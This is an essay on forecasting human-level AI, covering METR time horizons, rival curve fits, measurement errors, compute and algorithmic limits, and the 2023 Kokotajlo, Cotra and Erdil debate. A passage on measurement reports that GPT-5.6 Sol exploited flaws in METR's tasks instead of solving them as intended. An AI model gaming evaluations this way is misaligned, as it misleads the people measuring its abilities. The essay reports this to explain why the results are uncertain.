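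The argument doesn't establish when the extra acceleration begins or how strong it is. It also assumes that an AI as good as people would succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length, although people abandon or botch many long projects. The METR author warns that there is little data on this, and that different assumptions about it can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050 in the AI Futures Project's model.

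Progress sped up after 2023, but that could have been a one-time change. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, attributed it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no return to the old rate, but it doesn't show continued acceleration either, because METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was about three months (89 days).

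Some of the speed-up may also come from how time horizons are measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take people two minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

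This matters for 2024, when the best models were crossing that easy stretch. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, doubling every 2.6 months. But Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily for tasks longer than 30 minutes, so the easy stretch can't explain the growth from one hour to 40 hours.

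### The sigmoid forecast

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, which would mean that the apparently exponential growth had already begun to level off.

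The sigmoid matched the data very closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, that comparison favours the sigmoid because they fitted the horizon itself, whereas METR had fitted its logarithm. Being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale, estimating 10 minutes for a five-minute model gives a squared error of 25, while estimating 130 minutes for a two-hour model gives 100, even though the second estimate is proportionally much closer. A handful of models from 2025 therefore largely determined where the curve bent.

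A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best models around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 95 to 110 minutes on METR's original tasks, which puts the ceiling somewhere between three and four hours. These are the figures Metavert lists for models released after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
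| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours |
| Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

All six are above the ceiling where the curve predicted progress would level off. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, even the bottom of the confidence interval is above it. The change of tasks doesn't explain this, since Opus 4.5 had already scored 4.8 hours on the original tasks.

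Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies the effects of two technologies, each following its own sigmoid. These are the basic language model and training it to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens.

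The model's forecast was too low even before the point where it predicted growth would flatten. METR's long-run trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour, gives only five or six hours for July 2026, and Mythos Preview was well past that in April. The reasoning behind the model has held up better than its forecast. Ge and colleagues proved that when several technologies that each eventually level off arrive at regular intervals, the product of their effects keeps growing rapidly until the last one levels off. Years of apparently steady growth could therefore come from separate breakthroughs, in which case the growth would end if the breakthroughs did. They presented this as a plausible alternative and accepted that exponential growth might continue.

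### How far measurement errors move the date

METR's staff have published a long list of problems with their own measure, the most basic being that its tasks are too short to measure the best models. None of the 228 tasks took longer than 30 hours, and only five took 16 hours or more. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the data can't show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

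Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR's staff changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the best-fitting curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. People were timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks that look longest are the most likely to have been overestimated, just as the highest scores on a noisy exam tend to include some luck.

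By the formula, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor *k* moves the forecast date by log₂(*k*) doublings. The last column assumes each doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Use only private tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% shorter | 3 months later |
| Use another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 2 months later |
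| Correct for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% shorter, possibly 0–60% | 2 months later, possibly 0–5 |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | 28–47% longer | 1–2 months earlier |
| Measure visual computer use instead of software | 40–100 times shorter | 19–24 months later |

The figures for failed attempts come from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This supports the METR author's view that the slope, not the horizon of any one model, is the important result. The METR author had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

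An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour but its 40-hour tasks really take 20. The doubling time since February 2025 would then be 4.8 months instead of 3.9, and the projected date for tasks that take a working month would move from the summer of 2027 to early 2028. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November update are estimates, so nobody can yet rule out this kind of error.

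Cheating has made some results unreliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited flaws in the tasks instead of solving them as intended. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours by counting those attempts as failures, 71 hours by discarding them and over 270 hours by counting them as successes. At the current pace of progress, going from the lowest figure to the highest would take more than 16 months. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

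### Tasks unlike most jobs

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Very long horizons are hard to interpret because none of the tasks involves working back and forth with a person, whereas most months-long projects require collaboration. Results on these tasks can't settle the METR author's question of whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project if a manager gave it as much feedback as the person would get, or whether it could do the job completely independently.

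Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. METR found that they were about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, so a short one may mean a delay of a year or two rather than a permanent barrier. The METR author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

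The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR doesn't yet have enough tasks of this type to fit a trend.

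Data from inside the AI companies also suggest a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's use of AI with horizons extrapolated from METR's trend. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the companies' horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. A constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by about a year and a half, but Naam found that the gap was growing. If so, horizons in real work are doubling more slowly than METR's, and the delay will grow too. The comparison is rough, because the companies measured different work from METR's and the METR-style figures were converted from other benchmark scores.

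### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Those other scores came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI gives each model a single ability score, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. It treats a model's result on a benchmark as a logistic function of ability minus difficulty, much as METR does with task length, and chooses the values that best fit all the known results together. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. If GPT-4 was tested on an easy benchmark, a 2026 model on a hard one, and several models in between on both, the shared results link the two benchmarks.

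This avoids the main problem with MMLU, since Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones. It also averages out the peculiarities of individual tests. But a single number hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

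In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record, which Epoch AI had by then revised to 169. That gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a week later. Epoch AI judged the new record to be above the earlier trend, but a record comes from whichever company has just released a model, so one or two releases are weak evidence of a lasting change in pace.

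METR used the same index to estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR compared the company's gains since October 2025 with those between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can check public index scores, but not most of the evidence about what caused the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

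Forecasters can extend the index in a straight line, but its units have no natural meaning, so they need another way to decide which score counts as human level. They could convert points into task lengths. If the index rises 14 points a year while horizons double every 3.6 months, a doubling corresponds to about four points. Fable 5.2, which scores five points above GPT-6 Astra, would then have a horizon of a little over two working weeks. This conversion is subject to every doubt about METR's trend, and it also assumes that a doubling will keep corresponding to about four points.

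In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff, not even the two at the top of its index.

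## Whether the pace can last

Forecasters who extend a trend in time horizons or index scores assume that whatever has been driving it will keep doing so. Scher's second premise, that more money, talent and effort will go into AI every year, is a reason to expect this. But AI progress depends on several inputs, which could run short at different times.

| Input | What it contributes | What could slow its growth |
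|---|---|---|
| Spending | Pays for everything else | Company profits, and eventually the size of the economy |
| Chips | Do the computation | Chip factories take years to build |
| Power | Runs the data centres | Power plants take years to build too |
| Data | Gives models something to learn from | There is only one internet, and real-world experience is slow to collect |
| Researchers | Find better methods | The supply of skilled people, unless AI can do their work |
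| Algorithmic progress | Gets more ability from the same computation | Later discoveries may be harder to make, and testing them takes compute |

### Cheap growth happens only once

Cotra, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil compared their forecasts in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate that Habryka published. Cotra pointed out that AI companies had until recently trained their models on "chump change". A company spending so little can increase its training compute tenfold just by buying more of the chips already on the market. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, growth would be slower because it would need new data centres, new chip factories and more of the machines that equip those factories.

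The fast phase can't last because its cost rises too quickly. Training compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year. If a dollar buys 35% more computation each year, spending has to roughly triple every year to sustain that growth. GPT-4's final training run cost roughly $40 million. At that rate, the final run for a leading model would cost about $9 billion five years later and $2 trillion after ten. If spending then stopped growing and only the chips improved, compute would take 4.6 years to quadruple instead of one.

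This argument implies that human-level AI will probably arrive either soon, if the remaining cheap growth is enough to produce it, or much later, with little probability in between. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs would arrive before the cheap growth ran out, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. That difference explains part of the gap between their medians, which were 13 years away for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. Erdil, whose median was 40 years away, expected training runs to reach between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ operations in five to ten years and then run into shortages, without producing AI that could replace people in most jobs.

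### Several limits around 2030

According to a popular argument from early 2025, the same reasoning applies to the other inputs, and several limits will take effect at about the same time. The largest technology companies can pay for a $10 billion training run out of their profits, but a run ten times larger would require hundreds of billions in investment, and the next step would require trillions. AI chips were on course to use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take about 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the leading AI chips, could make five times as many by using capacity that now serves mobile phones, but making fifty times as many would be very difficult. Research staff can't keep multiplying either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and few companies could repeat that several times.

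On this argument, either AI becomes good enough by around 2030 to do much of the research and pay for its own growth, or progress slows considerably. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, progress that used to take one year would take 2.7 years.

If the argument is right, the chance of AGI in any given year should be highest before the early 2030s and lower afterwards. Whether AGI is likely by 2030 still depends on how much more progress is needed, which the argument about inputs doesn't establish. Outcomes between the two are also possible. Growth could fade over a decade, or AI that automates only part of the research could keep progress going at a moderate pace.

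### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put a number on the delay. In their model, METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves only as fast as companies increase the compute they use for experiments. If training and experiments both keep the same share of the total, the result is simple:

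future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means growth of the logarithm. Suppose compute has quadrupled every year while the horizon doubled every seven months. If compute then only doubles every year, its logarithm grows half as fast, and the horizon will take 14 months to double.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that the slower rate continues after that. Under these assumptions, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 by simple extrapolation. At 80% success, the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon starts further behind and more of its growth has to take place in the slow period.

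Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same methods but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute across about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the top. They don't regard this result as decisive.

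The most debatable assumption is that only a shortage of experiments holds back algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster without more compute. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the result. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding very large numbers of capable AI researchers could change the result much more.

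Progress in 2026 has already outpaced the model's forecast. A one-month horizon is 2.1 doublings away, and each would have to take about three years for AI to get there as late as 2033. At the latest measured rate, AI would get there in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would still delay longer horizons. But the fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is also hard to explain with the model. Under its rule, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about fifteenfold a year, unless something other than compute contributed.

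### The thousandfold forecast and the record

Training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Anthropic's 2023 forecast of roughly thousandfold growth in training compute over five years implied about 2 × 10²⁸ by early 2028. At a steady growth rate, training compute would have passed 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026.

That month, Anthropic's chief science officer published some of the company's internal data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than a thirtieth of the amount on that path. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan explained that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth in ability.

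These models also cost far less to train than Cotra had expected. At GPT-4's cost per operation, 10²⁶ operations come to about $200 million, not tens of billions. So cheap scaling lasted longer than Cotra predicted, at least for single training runs, because Anthropic could improve its models without reaching its limit.

The disclosure doesn't refute the thousandfold forecast, which covers the largest models from any company and runs until 2028. Kaplan's figure covers most but not all Claude models. It includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), but a commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Other companies may also have needed more compute to train their models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes that the company trains more efficiently than its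 competitors, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

A single training run also uses only part of a company's compute. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, lists experiments and synthetic data among its uses. Whitfill and colleagues based their model on total research compute, so small training runs don't contradict their model.

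### How fast algorithms have improved

In the 2023 debate, Erdil guessed that algorithmic progress was doubling effective compute about once a year, much more slowly than companies were scaling up compute itself. Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed. Later estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, well above the rates that older structured models assumed. Whitfill and colleagues estimated about 3.5-fold a year.

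Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training 44 times as efficient in six years, or a factor of about 1.9 per year.

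These rates compound to very different totals. The last column extends each rate over the three years and nine months between Anthropic's forecast and December 2026.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain from March 2023 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9× | 11× |
| Erdil's guess in 2023 | 2× | 13× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 110× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 830× |

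At the sixfold rate, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in December 2026 would match one trained with about 8 × 10²⁸ using the methods of early 2023. That is more than Anthropic's forecast implied for 2028 from compute alone. At the lowest rate, it would match one trained with about 10²⁷ operations.

The estimates disagree partly because they include different things. Patel and Han measured only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out reinforcement learning. The data in Kaplan's article suggest that this omits a lot. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 at predicting text, yet scored 137 to o3's 149.

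Some improvements also help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, so they would have missed most of the gain from such a technique. They suggest that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Algorithmic progress is therefore hard to separate from growth in compute. If training runs stopped growing, some of the measured progress in algorithms would stop too. Davidson thinks this effect is small when companies measure progress every few months, since compute doesn't grow much between measurements.

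### Right about the pace, wrong about the cause

Suppose two people in 2023 correctly forecast how capable AI would be in 2026. One expected training compute to grow two-hundredfold and algorithms to improve slowly, while the other expected slow growth in compute and fast improvement in algorithms. Although both were right about capability, they should now disagree about future progress. The first would expect it to slow when power and chip factories fall short. The second would worry more about running out of good ideas, or of the compute to test them.

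If Kaplan is right about what drove progress, the second person has the better explanation, at least for Anthropic. In that case, the limits on ever-larger training runs matter less for the next few years than the 2030 argument assumes. The first person also deserves less credit for the correct forecast, because it depended on two errors that happened to cancel and might not next time.

Kokotajlo was closer to right about what would drive progress. In the 2023 debate, he predicted that once AI could do the work of engineers at AI companies, most progress would come from better algorithms instead of more compute.

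Scher's premise holds up because it is so broad. "Talent, effort and money" covers researchers and experiments as well as training runs. A forecaster who extrapolated ability directly did not need to know which of these mattered most, but also cannot tell from the trend alone when it will end.

### Researchers, experiments and data

How long algorithms can keep improving depends partly on whether extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

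software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI quadruples research labour while compute stays the same, software progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If compute also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that METR overlooked this when it credited AI with 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below half. METR had acknowledged that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

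Under this formula, a shortage of chips would slow research without stopping it, since ten times the labour with no extra compute would still make progress 3.5 times as fast. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, the same extra labour would achieve nothing. A forecast for the 2030s depends more on which of the two is closer to the truth than on the exact year when power or chips run short. McCandlish expects that progress may speed up even if training runs hardly grow, because AI is taking over more of the work on algorithms.

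Data could also run short. Much of the improvement in training text that Patel and Han measured came from collecting more of the internet and filtering it more carefully, which developers can't do forever with a fixed amount of text. They could instead train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models, but Patel and Han did not test how well this works. They expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall if synthetic data works poorly, though they say they have no particular reason to believe it does. They also think automated researchers could speed up the work on data, because it consists largely of training models on different texts and comparing the results.

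Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks that experience of real work will be the scarcest kind of data. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his discussion with Cotra, he argued that an AI that books travel or shops has to learn from its failures inside real organisations. Those failures take time to collect, and people don't want to pay for an AI's mistakes. Cotra replied that AI might learn general skills from games, code and work inside AI companies, and then apply them elsewhere. They agreed on what would count as evidence. Narayanan said that strong performance on open-ended tasks after training on games would be evidence against a speed limit, as would an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell.

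Companies can also choose to slow down. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of its next frontier model, so that staff could work on security and alignment. Six weeks is about 40% of the time the horizon currently takes to double, so one such delay would barely change a forecast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company commit not to train models beyond certain limits until it can understand and monitor their behaviour well enough, which could matter more.

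### How other technology trends turned out

Even if no input runs short, a trend measured over a few years gives only a rough idea of the future. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) quantify this uncertainty by treating the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation *σ*. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year sets the technology back unless a later good year makes up for it.

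A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then:

*σ*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true drift. With four past changes, the variance is 3*σ*² after two years and 35*σ*² after ten, so the standard error grows from 1.7*σ* to 5.9*σ*. Future shocks account for most of the variance over two years, but the uncertain drift accounts for more than two-thirds of it over ten. If the forecaster also has to estimate *σ* from the same four changes, the expected squared error, measured against that estimate, is three times as large.

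Farmer and Lafond tested the method by going back to past dates and forecasting costs that were already on record. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many chemicals. After they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to cluster, the errors were about as large as the theory predicts. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts useless.

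Information about inputs did little to improve such forecasts in one large comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared simple time trends with Wright's law, which predicts cost from the total number of units ever produced. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and when one method made a large error, the other usually did too. The two methods give the same forecast if production grows at a steady rate, so production figures are most useful when that rate changes.

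These results probably make trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, a choice they could make only with hindsight. Nuclear electricity, one of the 13, became commercial in 1956, two years before the first practical use of solar cells. The price of solar modules then fell by a factor of more than 2,000, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose two- or threefold. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

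Some trends hold for decades and then end. The clock speeds of computer processors rose exponentially until the early 2000s, then levelled off at a few gigahertz because faster chips produced too much heat. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and total computing power kept growing. Extrapolating clock speed would therefore have given badly wrong forecasts after 2005, unlike extrapolating total computing power.

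The formula gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in AI trends. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily, and they fitted two curves to this relationship. If both curves held for a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, a forecast from four yearly changes would have a standard error of 0.7 to 1.3 years' worth of progress two years ahead, and 2.4 to 4.6 years' worth ten years ahead. This extrapolates the curves far beyond the data, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, improved at less than half that rate.

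The ten-year figure is probably too small for another reason. The formula assumes constant drift, but some of the growth behind AI's progress can't continue for ten years. No company can triple its spending every year until a training run costs $2 trillion, unless AI has already transformed the economy.

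## Whether the trend leads to human-level ability

AI could keep improving at its present pace for years and still not be able to do everything people can. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s onwards, described a "first-step fallacy", the belief that early success in a field shows it is on the way to its goal. Early programs could prove theorems in logic and translate simple sentences, and many researchers expected human-level intelligence to come from more of the same. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart's remark that this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

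Scher's third premise, that only a few more years of rapid progress separate AI from human level, is open to this objection. Better measurements of the progress don't answer it, because progress can speed up every year and still stop short of human level. But the objection doesn't show that any particular approach will stop short. To argue that, a sceptic has to name something AI will still be unable to do, so that others can check. Several people did so in 2023.

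### Three forecasts from the same evidence

In a debate that Habryka published in November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject, and they mostly agreed about what GPT-4 could do. Some of the gap between Kokotajlo and Cotra came from her argument that cheap growth in compute would soon run out. Much of the rest came from disagreement about GPT-4's weaknesses and how much they mattered.

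Cotra's main example was learning new skills from a few demonstrations. Humans evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah, yet with the same brains they can run companies and build rockets. She saw nothing like that in language models. When GPT-3 seemed to learn translation from a few examples, it had already learned English and French, and the examples only indicated which task to do. GPT-4 was better, since people could teach it a new party game. Erdil pointed to reports that it still couldn't play tic-tac-toe, although a full solution could well have been in its training text.

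Erdil thought this weakness would keep AI out of most jobs. He expected the systems of the early 2030s to be very good at some things but to have "bizarre failure modes" in others. Cotra, however, thought companies could get around the weakness by training AI directly on AI research. Such an AI would have instincts for coding, as grizzly bears have instincts for catching salmon, but would not be a good learner in general. She expected the gaps to cause many small difficulties, each needing more compute or more work to fix.

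GPT-4 was already fairly good at coding, and Kokotajlo couldn't believe that ten years and a ten-thousandfold increase in training compute separated it from an AI that could do an OpenAI engineer's remote work. Cotra thought that gap was about right. Since 2020 she had repeatedly expected impressive abilities to become valuable products sooner than they did.

Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives in late 2026, and all three gave the probability they would assign to AGI by 2027 after each event in it. He later stressed that the scenario was a thought experiment, about a year faster than his median forecast.

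| If this had happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (November 2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that can also operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Autumn 2024: many people use it as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Autumn 2025: millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
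| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at the company that made it | 95% | 87% | 95% |

By the autumn of 2025 in this scenario, Kokotajlo's odds would have grown by a factor of 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7, so the three would have learned roughly the same amount from the same progress. Most of their disagreement was already there in November 2023, when their odds were 1:1, 1:4 and about 1:16. This helps to explain why their forecasts didn't quickly converge as they watched AI improve.

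Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% is the exception. He took the last event to mean that AI was running the whole company, which he would already consider AGI. If AI automated the research but couldn't do the company's other work, he would raise his estimate slightly or not at all. Cotra and Kokotajlo expected AI that was very good at research and mediocre at other work, and thought its research would then produce the abilities it lacked.

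### Obstacles that nobody can name

Erdil's long timeline depended less on GPT-4's known weaknesses than on problems that nobody had thought of. He gave only even odds that compute-based models captured most of what matters. If they didn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected it to take a long time, like other technologies that seem possible but that nobody has a plan for building. He gave a one-in-three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

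Kokotajlo asked why the "boring process of engineering" that Erdil foresaw after 2030 should take 30 years, when it might as well take 3 or 300. Erdil replied that his median reflected the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition. He considered 300 years implausible because hardware would improve so much by then, but he had no derivation for the rest of his estimate. Scher's estimate of 3 to 12 years and Erdil's of 40 therefore have a similar basis in intuition, although Erdil was more explicit about it.

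They also disagreed about Hofstadter's law, Douglas Hofstadter's joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Erdil applied it by multiplying, so larger estimates get larger corrections. Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. In his view, the law describes the planning fallacy, which affects people who imagine a series of steps and forget what can go wrong. He argued that people who extend a measured trend, such as decades of improvement in computer chips, don't need to halve its slope to allow for surprises, because past delays have already slowed the trend.

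His own median included such a correction. He could easily imagine AGI by 2025, which was two years away, and he doubled the two years to four because the scenario was a plan. He found it very implausible that he should add 15 years.

Kokotajlo is right about the slope, but a forecaster also has to estimate how far along the trend human-level ability lies, and surprises can affect that estimate. Suppose someone thinks AGI needs a time horizon of one month, but it needs ten. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, AGI arrives 3.3 doublings, or one year, later than forecast. If it needs a hundred months, it arrives two years later than forecast. On an exponential trend, even a large underestimate of the requirement adds a fixed and fairly short delay, which supports adding time to the forecast rather than multiplying it.

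This no longer works if the obstacle is a missing ability that the trend doesn't measure. If jobs need AI to learn from experience, and time horizons can grow without that ability, then no number of doublings is enough and the delay could be any length. Erdil's multiplication is a crude way to allow for this possibility.

Soon after the debate, AI companies did meet an obstacle. In early 2025 Kokotajlo reported that large new models were arriving more slowly than he had expected, apparently because training text was running short, a problem he had expected only around GPT-6. But AI had improved faster than he expected at long practical tasks, so his median stayed at 2027. Cotra had also seen AI improve at those tasks almost twice as fast as she had forecast.

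### How the 2023 forecasts have fared

Erdil described his median scenario in enough detail for others to check it.

| What Erdil expected in November 2023 | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps 2028 | It did so in 2025 |
| Single laboratories earn about $30 billion a year | About 2033 | By early 2025, growth pointed to 2026 |
| Training runs reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ operations | 2028 to 2033 | Most Claude models of 2026 used under 10²⁶ |
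| AI meets some definitions of AGI but can't do an ordinary job | Early 2030s | A fair description of late 2026 |
| AI still can't replace an engineer at OpenAI | 2030 | Open |

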